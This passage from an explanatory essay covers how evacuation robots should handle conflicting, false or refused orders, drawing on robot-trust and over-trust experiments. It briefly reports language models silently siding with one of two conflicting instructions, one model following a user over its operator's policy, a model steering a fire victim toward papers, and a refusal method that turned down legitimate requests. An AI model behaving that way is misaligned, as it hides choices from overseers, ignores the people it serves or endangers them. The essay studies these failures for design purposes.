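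A formula does exactly what it says, which may be less than its writer meant. A robot can satisfy the deadline rule by reaching the exit alone, having lost its group on the way. Hu and colleagues had a rule for this. If a wall came between the robot and the person, or they were too far apart, the robot had to get back near the person within 160 seconds. The return rule has a gap too, because a robot whose escort never finishes never has to go back. It is safer to start the clock when the robot leaves:

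G (robot leaves junction → F[0, 240 s] robot at junction)

The rules can also contradict each other. At five people per square metre, people stand about 45 centimetres apart, so a robot among them cannot stay a metre from everyone. When no movement satisfies the rules, the robot described by Hu and colleagues stops, reports why, and resumes once the cause is gone. Stopping is sensible with one person in a corridor, but in a packed crowd the robot would become an obstacle. The distance rule should therefore apply only when there is room, and a low speed limit should replace it in a dense crowd.

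A deadline can cause the same problem. People in the study had three minutes to get out, but the robot's deadline was ten minutes so that the software would always find a solution. The robot still tried to reach the exit as soon as it could. A real operator could likewise give the robot a target to aim for and a separate rule that makes it stop if the rule can't be met.

### The parent and the child

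Temporal logic can require the robot to return within four minutes, but not say whether it should leave in the first place. Suppose a mother at the junction asks the robot to escort her upstairs to fetch her son. If it goes, ten other people will still be inside when the safe time runs out. That doesn't mean they will all die. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points to each person's risk of death, while the escort raises the boy's chance of survival by 30 points. Then

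expected loss = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 lives

expected gain = 1 × 0.30 = 0.3 lives

and the robot should go. If the added risk is 5 points each, the expected loss is 0.5 lives and it should stay. The answer flips at 3 points.

The table shows the gain minus the loss, in expected lives, for a wider range of guesses.

| Boy's chance rises by | Ten people's risk rises by 1 point each | By 2 points | By 5 points |
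|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 30 points | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 50 points | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0 |

The 30 points must measure the difference the robot makes. If the mother would go up anyway and probably find her son without help, the escort adds much less. The sum should also include any change in her own risk.

The form of the rule can matter more than the numbers. In every cell of the table, a hard limit against leaving anyone inside after the safe time makes the robot stay, while a worst-off-first rule makes it go, provided the boy starts and remains the person least likely to survive. Only a rule that adds up expected deaths makes the robot's choice depend on the risk. That rule is best here, for the reason given earlier about small risks to many people.

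In a real fire, the robot would not know whether the added risk was 2 points or 5. If both are equally likely, the average is 3.5 and staying is slightly better, but half the time it is the wrong choice. This is when the robot should ask for help. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, a method for deciding whether a robot should carry out an order, refuse it or ask, gives the condition. Asking is worthwhile if

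cost of asking + expected cost of deciding afterwards < expected cost of the best decision now

The robot can radio the control room while it goes on directing people, so the ten lose nothing. If the answer is 2 points, the escort still saves lives on balance as long as the wait has cut the boy's 30 points by less than 10. If his chances drop by one point every three seconds, the control room has half a minute to answer.

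Better still, the robot can ask whether someone else can go. A firefighter or a second robot might give the boy the same 30 points without leaving the junction empty, and a firefighter can carry him. The robot should send this request even when its own calculation favours going. The request should include the floor, the room and the boy's age, and the robot should tell the mother truthfully whether anyone has answered.

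If nobody answers in time, the robot needs a default. With the figures above, it should stay at the junction and keep calling, but it shouldn't stop the mother from going up alone. The uncertainty in these numbers will usually be larger than the difference between them, so the robot will have to use the default in many cases. The operator should therefore choose the default for each building using simulated fires.

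### False rank and opposite orders

The robot also has to decide how sure it must be that an order is genuine. Suppose a man in a high-visibility jacket says he is a fire officer and tells the robot to send everyone to the other staircase. Derner sets a cost for each mistake. Carrying out an unsafe order costs 20, refusing a good one costs 4, and asking costs 1 if the order is good and 2 if it is unsafe. An order from somebody with no right to give it counts as unsafe. If p is the probability that the order is good, the robot should

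- carry it out if p > 18/19, or about 95 per cent
- refuse if p < 2/5, or 40 per cent
- ask if p is in between

So a robot that is 90 per cent sure the officer is genuine should ask. If the cost of sending people the wrong way were five times higher, at 100, the robot would have to be 99 per cent sure before obeying. The cost of refusing a genuine officer in a fire should also be higher than 4. If it is 10, the robot should refuse outright only when it is less than 18 per cent sure the officer is genuine.

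The robot has to ask a question that an impostor can't answer. "Are you sure?" is useless, because an impostor will say yes. The robot should ask for the coded card or check with the control room. In Derner's tests, a scripted person who had given an unsafe order answered the robot's question with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The method was tested on 142 unsafe orders with three language models in two settings each, and it carried out none of them in 852 trials. But it refused at once in 849 of those trials, so the scripted person had a chance to insist in only three. The method was also more cautious with good household orders, carrying out 72 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 92 per cent when the model chose for itself. In a fire, that caution could lead to a lot of unnecessary questions.

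An impostor might also try to make the robot disobey. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to override orders and wants a second layer of protection around that ability. For instance, somebody with a smoke canister could make a robot stop using a safe route. This is another reason to let the incident commander confirm an order after seeing the robot's warning.

When two people give opposite orders, the ranking set out earlier usually settles it. If a steward says left and the incident commander says right, the robot goes right and tells the steward why. If two evacuees shout opposite directions, the robot keeps to its plan while it checks both routes. The ranking can't settle a conflict between two officers of equal rank, so the robot should continue with its last confirmed order if that still looks safe, tell both officers that they disagree, and ask the person above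 them.

Research on household robots supports telling people about the conflict. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social skills, a robot facing a conflict between two residents has to name the people affected and then propose a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. It fails if it just carries on. *COMMET* (2025) instead has a language model choose a response from the urgency of the situation and the user's past preferences. Learning preferences makes sense in a home, but a station robot has thousands of users and should not use one person's habits to direct the others.

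### Robots that take orders in plain speech

A *language model* lets people speak to a robot normally instead of using fixed commands, but it is a risky place to keep the rule about whose orders count. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that such models, especially commercial ones, were good at detecting conflicts between instructions when asked to look for them, but didn't always mention the conflicts when simply given the task. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing instructions with no rule about which took priority. The models could identify the conflict if asked directly, yet often followed one side without saying so. Even their apparent compromises sometimes favored one side. If a robot did this with two officers, each might think it was following their order.

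Naming the conflict isn't enough either. In an example from *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a model received five contradictory instructions for a software task, including one from its operator's policy and one from the current user. It listed all five and then followed the user's because it was the "most immediate and explicit". A robot that applied the same reasoning on a staircase would obey the most recent shouted command.

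*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) described a burning building to several language models and asked each to choose one of four directions. In the simple version, every model reported chose the exit in all 100 trials. When the description added that the person's important thesis papers were in the building, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still always chose the exit, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 67 per cent of trials. It sent the person to the papers in 32 per cent, and once to a server room mentioned only in the list of possible answers. The test used a single written scenario, and newer models have since replaced these ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a robot built today would behave. But the difference between the two Gemini versions shows that an operator can't assume an upgrade is safe and has to repeat the tests after each one.

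Telling the model how serious each mistake would be helps less reliably than calculating the decision separately from the model's answers. Derner compared the two methods using small models from late 2026. On household orders like those used to set up the calculation, it made less serious mistakes with all six model settings. For a factory arm and a delivery robot, the difference was statistically clear in only two of the six. The calculation also needed eleven answers from the model for each decision, instead of one, which could be too slow for a crowded junction. A version that needed only two answers did nearly as well but carried out two unsafe household orders, one of them after the person insisted.

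In a cautious design, the language model turns "My mum's on the third floor, she can't do stairs!" into a short record of who is asking, what they want, where and how urgently. Ordinary software then checks the person's rank by card or with the control room, applies the limits and chooses the action. The model puts the answer into words. It can still get the floor number wrong, so the robot should repeat the details back: "Third floor, cannot use stairs. I'm telling the fire crew."

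## Getting people to accept a refusal

Even when a robot understands a request and is right to refuse it, the person may stay and argue or go the wrong way. Researchers have hardly tested how evacuees react to a refusal. In most of the relevant experiments, a robot asks people to follow it when money, a crowd or a more familiar exit gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

### Pulling ahead or waiting

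Hu and colleagues compared two ways of guiding people who would rather do something else before leaving. Their 20 participants, whose average age was 22, each had three minutes to leave a simulated school full of smoke. The school contained 40 items, and each one a participant collected was worth more than the last, from 5 cents for the first to 95 cents for the tenth. Anyone still inside after three minutes lost all the money.

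Everyone played two rounds, on different routes and with a different robot each time. The *nudging* robot headed for the exit immediately and came back only if it lost sight of the person. The *waiting* robot followed the person until they pressed a button telling it to lead the way out. Both displayed a map with arrows. Thirty people had tried an earlier version and hardly noticed any difference between the two robots once the evacuation began, so the researchers revised the temporal-logic rules that controlled the robots.

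Only 10 per cent of participants got out in time in the first round, compared with 85 per cent in the second. The success rate didn't clearly depend on the robot in either round. In the first round, though, the nudging robot got people closer to the exit. After one minute, people with the nudging robot had 80 per cent of the distance left, compared with 89 per cent for people with the waiting robot. When time ran out, the figures were 17 and 36 per cent, although that gap was not statistically significant. In the second round, people with the waiting robot had caught up after two minutes. People found the nudging robot clearer, more helpful and easier to trust in the first round, but in the second they liked the waiting robot just as much or slightly more.

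A study this small can't show which robot is better. Only two people escaped in the first round, so even if both had the same robot, that could easily be chance. The researchers also compared the robots on many measures, so a few chance differences are likely. They had no group without a robot, so both robots may have been no better than an exit sign. The clearest result is the effect of practice, and an operator could learn more from this study about the value of drills than about robots. Fifteen of the 20 people failed the first time and succeeded the second, despite a new route and a different robot. Five said they had underestimated how big the building was or how long it would take to leave.

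The participants' comments are more useful to a designer. Eleven said the waiting robot got in their way as they left rooms. Seven followed the nudging robot more willingly because they felt they had to keep up, and one was afraid of losing it. Fourteen became more willing to follow when the danger seemed to increase, for example when the siren started. One thought the smoke was getting thicker, though it never changed. Seven wanted more information, such as the distance to the exit and the time left.

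Thirteen people stopped following the robot once they saw the exit. That is fine if the exit is safe and has room. But if a robot has to send people away from an overloaded exit, they will probably resist most where they can already see the door. The robot should therefore stand at the last junction before the exit comes into view.

### Leading people all the way or handing them on

A robot that refuses an escort can still point the person to another robot, but few people followed such directions in the virtual experiment mentioned earlier. Nayyar and Wagner ran it online with 480 people, as they report in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or by an obviously roundabout route. Then an emergency began, and the participant had 40 seconds to get out. The robot silently gestured with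 its arms toward an exit on the right. For half the participants, a crowd ran to the left. The exits on both sides were out of sight and equally far away.

| Situation | Followed a robot that led all the way | Followed robots that handed people on |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
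| Crowd going the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

Leading people all the way worked much better in every situation except the last, where the difference could be chance.

People behaved very differently when they met a physical robot and heard an alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a robot experiment without warning the participants. The robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The study involved 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and 95.28 per cent of participants followed the robot. That percentage doesn't give a whole number of people out of 112, but 101 out of 106 would fit. It also combines individuals and groups, so it could hide a difference between them. People waited about equally long before leaving in all the conditions, but the whole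 evacuation took less time with several robots than with one.

People have more to lose by ignoring a robot when they hear a smoke alarm in a real building than when they see the robot on a screen. The participants had also come to take part in a robot experiment, which may have made them more willing to follow than visitors to a shopping centre would be. Even so, the result suggests that most people in a fire will accept a longer route without much argument, and that using several robots may work better than the online figures imply. This willingness can be dangerous, because people also follow faulty robots. In a recent virtual-reality study, nearly three in five followed one that had got lost and admitted mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*.

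### Competing with the crowd

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues returned to the hardest case, in which the robot had made a mistake and the crowd was running the other way. This time the robot gave people a message, then led them all the way. They tested four messages on 240 new participants and compared the results with those for the silent robot in the earlier experiment.

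| What the robot added to its invitation to follow | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| The invitation alone | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did clearly better than silence. The experiment included an empty reason, "Because I am a robot", to test whether any explanation would work, and it made no clear difference. The most persuasive message was false, because both exits were equally far away. An operator can use that wording only when the robot is pointing to the closest exit. Otherwise the robot needs a true reason, such as "That exit is full", which the experiment did not test.

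A second experiment compared a 14-word message with a 64-word one that described the emergency and how the robot knew the exits. The short message persuaded 42 per cent and the long one 39 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The long message added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but the test statistic it prints corresponds to about 0.05, so the delay is less certain than reported. In the first experiment, giving a short reason did not clearly take longer than saying nothing.

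A long message would probably be a bigger disadvantage when spoken. At 150 words a minute, 64 words take about 26 seconds and 14 words take less than six. On the staircase in the earlier example, where 2.6 people arrive each second, more than 50 people would pass the robot during those extra 20 seconds.

People may be better than robots at persuading evacuees not to follow a crowd. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), 131 participants each chose between two exits from a virtual metro station eight times. In some scenarios, up to 20 virtual evacuees went right while a fire warden, either a member of the metro staff or a firefighter in full kit, whistled and pointed left.

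With 20 evacuees going right and no warden, 28 per cent of participants went left. A staff member raised this to 85 per cent and a firefighter to 92 per cent, although the overall difference between the two kinds of warden was uncertain. Lu and colleagues calculate that it would take about 78 evacuees to cancel the influence of one staff member and 94 to cancel that of a firefighter, both far more than the 20 they tested. A single evacuee attracted about as many people as ten did, so a crowd's influence may not grow steadily with its size, as the calculation assumes it does.

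By comparison, only 2 per cent of people followed the pointing robots when a crowd ran the other way. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap, since the metro participants only had to press a button, while the others had to find their way out before time ran out. But the gap is large enough that the control room should send a steward to any important junction where people are ignoring a robot.

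When no steward is available, the robot can at least say who made the decision. In a Toronto experiment, 32 people trusted a robot's help more when it was assisting a person in charge than when it was in charge itself (Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*). In a 2025 SKEMA interview, *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, the marketing researcher says that people follow robots' instructions less than humans' largely because they feel less fairly treated. "The station manager has closed this platform" may therefore work better than "I cannot let you through", provided the manager did close it.

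It is less clear that a robot should sound fierce. Wagner recommends forceful gestures and firm commands. But *Robot authority and human obedience* reports a test of a robot security guard in a public building, in which how aggressive the robot seemed to people had no significant effect on whether they obeyed it. A robot may still have to be loud to be heard over an alarm.

### Giving a reason for the refusal

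Webb and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a refusal. Their paper shares its main title, *When Robots Say No*, with the simulation study discussed earlier. The 38 participants played firefighters in a computer game with a robot teammate, and some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot refused to come because it was helping someone else get out, out of the player's sight. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the other half read that the robot couldn't come right now and had to help someone evacuate first. Either way, it came back 30 seconds later.

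| Trust in the robot, out of 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Just after it | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| At the end of the game | 6.2 | 7.9 |

Giving the reason did little to soften the refusal at first, but it helped trust recover. Players who got the reason also rated the robot higher on integrity and teamwork after the game than before it, while those who read "I'm busy" rated it lower. But on a longer questionnaire about trust, the average score fell almost as much with the reason (5.8 points) as without it (6.4 points).

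The longer message also implied that the robot would come back, so the experiment can't show whether the reason or the prospect of help made the difference. An evacuee may not benefit from either in the same way, because the players had the rest of the game to get over the refusal, while someone on a staircase has a few seconds to decide where to go. Webb and colleagues measured people's trust in the robot, but not whether they accepted a different exit. A reason is still worth giving if it takes only a few words, particularly in an office or station where people will meet the robot again.

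The kind of reason a robot gives may also affect whether people accept its refusal. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. So a guidance robot would probably do better to say "The platform is full" than "I have decided not to open the gate".

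People also judge whether a robot treats everyone alike. Hindi (2026), in *Focus on AI*, summarizes a paper by Ye and Robert, who ran an online video experiment about security robots with 372 people in the US. The experiment tested fairness in how the robot treated people and in the outcomes they got. Both increased cooperation because people felt that a fair robot shared their values. There was no clear evidence that fairness increased cooperation by making people feel obliged to obey. People who thought the robot was effective were more likely to feel that it shared their values and that they should obey it.

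A later paper by Ye and Robert, *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), found that clear explanations and consistent enforcement made people trust robots in positions of authority more, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026). Participants watched videos and did not risk missing a train, so neither paper shows how many passengers will put up with a closed gate. But both support using the same words for everybody and explaining visible exceptions. If a gate refuses one passenger and then opens for a paramedic, it should say "Medical staff coming through", or the passenger may think the rule is arbitrary.

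### What to say and when to stop

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for refusing an evacuee, so this one combines the findings above with some common sense.

The robot should first check any new information the person gives it, such as a report of smoke on the stairs. If it still has to refuse the request, it should give one reason and one thing to do, in no more than about 15 words. It should keep pointing the right way while it speaks, so that other people don't have to wait for directions.

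If the robot has an alternative the person can use, it should offer it in its first answer. It shouldn't send someone to a steward who has left, or say "Help is coming" when it has only asked for help. If there is no alternative, it should give only the reason for refusing and the way out.

The table gives possible wording for requests the robot has decided to refuse. The robot may use a line only when it is true.

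| Request | First answer | If the person insists |
|---|---|---|
| "I want another exit" | "That exit is full. Exit B is clear, down this corridor." | "There is a long queue there. Exit B has none." |
| "Wait for my friend" | "We have to keep moving. Where is your friend?" | "I've told staff where to look. Please come with us." |
| "Take me back for my bag" | "I have to stay here for other people. Please leave this way." | "There is smoke upstairs. The way out is here." |
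| "Take me back for my child" | "Which floor and room? I'm calling the fire crew." | "The crew has the message. I'm waiting for an answer." |
| "Stay with me, I cannot walk" | "I'm calling someone to help you. Are you hurt?" | "I have to guide people here. Staff know where you are." |
| "Let me through, I will miss my train" | "The platform is full. Everybody has to wait until it clears." | "The station manager closed it. Staff over there can help you." |

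A robot can refuse a command plainly without being rude. Williams and colleagues (2024) found that people expect a robot to adjust how politely it responds to an improper command, but don't expect it to copy human manners exactly. Opening with "I'm terribly sorry, but would you possibly mind" would delay the instruction by three seconds.

After the second answer, the robot should stop arguing. The two answers take about ten seconds to say, while 156 people would go by during a full minute of argument on the staircase. A robot at a junction can turn to the next people and keep pointing. A robot leading a group should set off slowly and stay in sight, as the nudging robot did, because some people will follow once it moves. Moving away may persuade someone who is looking for a bag, but the robot must first check that the person can follow, so that it doesn't abandon someone with a broken ankle.

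The robot should reconsider its refusal when someone gives a new reason, for example when a man who has twice asked for the lift then says he has a heart condition. If someone doesn't seem to have understood the refusal, the robot should switch to another language or a gesture. If it leaves anyone behind, it should tell staff where they are and what they wanted.

People who know the building may need less pressure. Hu and colleagues suggest that a robot could follow experienced residents or emergency workers and let them decide when to go. Their second-round results weakly support this idea. Such a robot must also keep out of doorways, or it will cause the blockages that participants complained about.

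### Families who will not separate

There is little evidence about how families respond to robots in an evacuation. Lu and colleagues mention the general finding that people in emergencies move towards familiar people and places. A robot should therefore expect a family to stay together and avoid directions that would split it up.

Keeping a family together delays the rest of the crowd very little. Suppose a robot is sending every second person to Exit B when a family of four arrives. If it sends all four to Exit A, that queue has two more people than planned. At 1.3 people per second, they take about a second and a half to get through the door. The robot can rebalance the queues by sending two extra people to Exit B. If it splits the family instead, a parent may turn round and push back through the crowd to find a child.

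It is harder when one member of the family is slow. If a grandmother needs ten minutes on the stairs, her family will probably take ten minutes too. The robot should ask them to keep to one side so that others can pass, and call someone to help her. Once the helper arrives, the robot can suggest that one adult take the children ahead, and name a place to meet. It shouldn't tell the family to leave her alone on the stairs. If the adults decide to stay with her, it should let the fire crew know about all of them.

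Sometimes a family won't leave because somebody is missing. The robot can't honestly tell them that he is safe, and repeating the directions to the exit won't answer their worry. It should ask for his name, his age and where they last saw him, pass this on, and tell the family where staff will bring him if they find him. If the family still wants to wait, the robot should direct them out of the main flow, to a place staff have confirmed is safe for now. If smoke starts to reach that place, it should tell them and urge them again to leave. If somebody finds the missing person, every robot should get the news immediately so that the one nearest the family can tell them.

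## Keeping people from following a robot that is wrong

Persuading people to follow a robot only helps if the robot is right. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner warns that a robot with an outdated map could lead evacuees to an exit that no longer exists. Smoke may also have reached a staircase since the robot last checked it. In such cases, people need to ignore the robot, but experiments suggest that many will follow it anyway.

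*Over-trust* means relying on a robot when the available evidence indicates that it is wrong or unfit. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues write in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* that people who over-trust a robot underestimate how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error could cause, or both.

A robot should give weight to requests partly because they often contain information about the danger. A woman who asks for another exit may have seen smoke at this one. If she gives in as soon as the robot repeats its directions, the robot loses the best evidence of its mistake, and the people behind her may follow her into the smoke.

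An experiment with a simulated armed drone measured how often people give in to a robot that disagrees with them. Participants saw eight pictures of targets for less than a second each, marked as friend or enemy, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, according to UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024). Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final answers only about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Someone who has just walked out of a smoky corridor should be surer of what they saw than these participants were, so fewer people may give in during a fire.

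### The 2016 smoke experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the real purpose. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. In some cases it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice on the way.

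While the participant read a magazine article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 participants counted in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that four others took part, of whom two stayed in the room and two were left out for unrelated reasons. The group that had seen the robot perform badly was small, at 13 people, but the result is unlikely to be a fluke. If only three in four people would follow an unreliable robot, all 13 would do so about one time in 40.

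The researchers also tested other robot failures with a few more people. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way during the emergency, and even then most people did not leave the way they had come in.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) combines the results. Of the 29 people whose robot had failed in some way, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 whose robot had not failed. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 14 of 16 in the follow-up tests. These figures overstate obedience because they include people who waited beside the robot instead of going where it pointed. Waiting is also dangerous in a fire, but it calls for a different remedy.

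The main experiment is weaker evidence of over-trust than it appears. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and there was smoke in the hallway people had come through, so they could reasonably have thought it was directing them to a better way out. The experiment shows that people will overlook a robot's earlier mistakes, but not that they will follow it into danger. The dark-room trial tested that more directly, but on only a handful of people.

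The researchers had expected people to abandon the unreliable robot because people had done so in online experiments. In an online maze described as an emergency, the share of people who chose to use the robot fell by half after it guided them badly once. In a version where people earned a bonus for getting out quickly, the share fell by only 30 per cent. Some of those players kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought it was better than no guide.

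Wagner and colleagues suggest several reasons why the people in the smoke behaved differently. Some assumed the smoke was part of the experiment, and others didn't feel they were in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. If they didn't realize they had a choice, "trust" may be the wrong word for what they did. Designers should consider that the lights and gestures that make a robot easy to see can also distract people from the exit sign.

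### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

A study led by the University of California, Merced, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026, tested whether people would follow a robot towards danger. 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, reports that about 300 students took part. They began in a detailed virtual copy of the real laboratory. In the fire scenario, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass.

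Before the emergency, the robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When it then told people to follow it, 59 per cent went past safe exits or hiding places towards the fire or gunfire. The figure was 69 per cent for a humanoid robot and 49 per cent for one that didn't look human. People who liked the robot were more likely to follow it. When the robot shut down instead, everybody escaped or hid immediately.

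The shutdown result matters most for a designer because it suggests that people knew how to get to safety and that the robot led them away from it. In the shooting scenario, as Holbrook and colleagues described it earlier, a separate group had a robot that told them there was an emergency and that it was powering down. The other participants saw characters escape through nearby exits while the robot told them to hide and then tried to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman.

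If the 300 students were divided equally among two rob
groups and a shutdown group, each had about 100 students, and a 20-point gap between the robots would rarely occur by chance. The researchers think that stress narrows people's attention and makes them want company, which is dangerous when that company is a robot that makes mistakes. The link between liking the robot and following it fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

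A robot can also harm people by keeping them where they are. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, mentions a study in which over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. In 2001, people at the World Trade Center were also wrongly told over loudspeakers to stay.

### Objections to the experiments

Most participants in both studies were students, who may be more willing to trust a machine. The online experiment by Nayyar and colleagues used adults with an average age of about 37, and only 12 per cent followed a silent robot that had made a mistake. But about 78 per cent followed a crowd running the other way, and there was no real smoke, so the lower figure may have nothing to do with age. The objection about student participants therefore still stands, and the operator of a care home has almost no relevant evidence.

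People may also follow a robot because they think the experimenter wants them to. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists this among the 2016 researchers' doubts, along with politeness. Holbrook and colleagues designed their virtual-reality study to address this. The robot tells participants that they can go anywhere, follows them for two minutes while they explore, and lets them choose the way out of the first building. In the second building, it tells them that they can use any visible exit. These are good precautions, but the same robot also explains the study and teaches people how to walk in virtual reality. Participants might well see it as the experimenter's assistant, so some of the 59 per cent may still reflect obedience to the experimenter.

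Politeness is a weaker objection, because people may be polite to a robot in a real fire too. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot asked unsuspecting people to let it into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70 per cent of the time, even when it wasn't disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in.

Another objection concerns the robot's label, "Emergency Guide Robot". A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) pointed out that finding a conference room was not the robot's main job, so someone who had seen it get lost could still think it was good at emergencies. That may explain part of the 2016 result, but not the Merced one, where the robot was supposedly there to show people round new campus buildings. The objection also wouldn't reassure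 an operator, because a real evacuation robot will probably carry a similar label.

None of the participants was in real danger, because research ethics forbids it. The Merced students seem to have taken the threat seriously, since everyone whose robot shut down fled or hid. A student might still follow a robot towards a virtual fire out of curiosity. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people chose exits similarly in virtual and physical buildings, but the physical emergency was staged too. An operator should therefore expect some people to follow a faulty robot, but should not treat 59 per cent as a forecast.

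Schneier also wants to know how a robot compares with other authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit. People may over-trust anyone who seems to be in charge. Neither experiment included a human guide who had made the same mistakes, so it isn't clear that replacing the robot with a steward would solve the problem.

### Admitting uncertainty and looking less human

General warnings that a robot may be wrong have done badly at keeping people from following it. The drone operators knew that the robot had limited abilities and could give bad advice. Some of the 2016 participants had heard that their robot was broken, and the Merced robot admitted its own mistakes.

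A specific warning might work better because it tells people what to look for. For example, the robot could say, "I can't see past the next door. Turn back if you see smoke." None of these experiments tested such a message. It will also make some people hesitate at a safe door. The robot should use it only when it can't see the route, or people will learn to ignore it.

There is better evidence for changing the robot's appearance, since the less human robot in the Merced study attracted 20 percentage points fewer followers. UC Merced's profile of the laboratory recommends avoiding very humanlike designs in some settings. But 49 per cent of people still followed the less human robot, which is a lot if the robot is leading them towards a fire. In the drone experiment, robots that looked nothing like people were almost as persuasive as humanlike ones.

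*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people became more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. But they were talking to the robot rather than escaping with it, so a designer shouldn't count on the same suspicion in an emergency. A sensible evacuation robot would have bright lights and clear arrows but no face, because people need to see it but don't need to like it.

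### Withdrawing and using the exit signs

The robot can also stop giving directions when its sensor readings conflict, for example when its map shows an exit where its camera shows a wall. The results from the Merced shutdown group are encouraging, but those people had safe exits or hiding places nearby. In thick smoke, people may have no idea where to go if the robot stops giving directions.

A robot that stops guiding people should also tell them so. Some participants in the 2016 study stood beside a robot that was no use to them, and a robot that goes quiet could leave people waiting for its next instruction. The robot should lower its arms, switch off its arrows and say, "I can't guide you. Follow the exit signs." If only one route is in doubt, it can keep directing people along another it has checked.

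This remedy works only for errors the robot can detect. If builders have put up a fence beyond an exit, the map and the camera may both show the door, but neither would reveal the fence.

Exit signs let people check the robot for themselves. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* describes an early simulation with 15 male students, four of whom said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away. Most participants complained that the robot often passed a nearby exit, and suggested that it give a reason. But the Merced participants went past safe exits anyway, so signs alone are not enough. The robot should point to the nearest usable sign and never lead anyone past a marked exit without saying why.

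An open door may help more than a sign. Robinette and Howard describe an experiment by Benthorn in an Ikea store, where people preferred to leave by the front even when they could see closed exit doors nearby. They were more likely to use an exit if it was open and they could see outdoors through it, however far away it was. Where fire rules allow, an operator could have the outer doors open automatically when the alarm sounds.

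A robot that always followed fixed signs would lose its main advantage over them, the ability to react to the fire. When it has to contradict a sign, it should briefly say why, such as "Smoke behind that door", and ask the control room to check.

### Treating objections as evidence

People coming from the direction of a danger may know about it before the robot does. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot's route is blocked, and five people who have just come from there pass the robot. If the route is blocked, each person has a 60 per cent chance of objecting. If it is clear, each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, perhaps because the route is longer. Each objection then multiplies the odds that the route is blocked by 6, and each person who says nothing multiplies them by 0.44.

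Now suppose over-trust makes people withhold two-thirds of their objections, roughly the share of choices that people reversed in the drone experiment. The probability of objecting falls to 20 per cent if the route is blocked and 3.3 per cent if it is clear. An objection still multiplies the odds of a blockage by 6, but silence now multiplies them by 0.83 and is therefore much weaker evidence that the route is clear.

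| People who object, out of five | Chance the route is blocked, if people speak freely | Chance it is blocked, if two-thirds of objections go unspoken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% |
| One | 1% | 13% |
| Two | 14% | 52% |
| Three | 69% | 89% |

A robot that treats silence as agreement would therefore estimate the risk at 14 per cent after two objections, when it is about 50 per cent. With these numbers, two objections are a good reason for the robot to stop sending people that way until it has checked the route, provided there is another safe way out.

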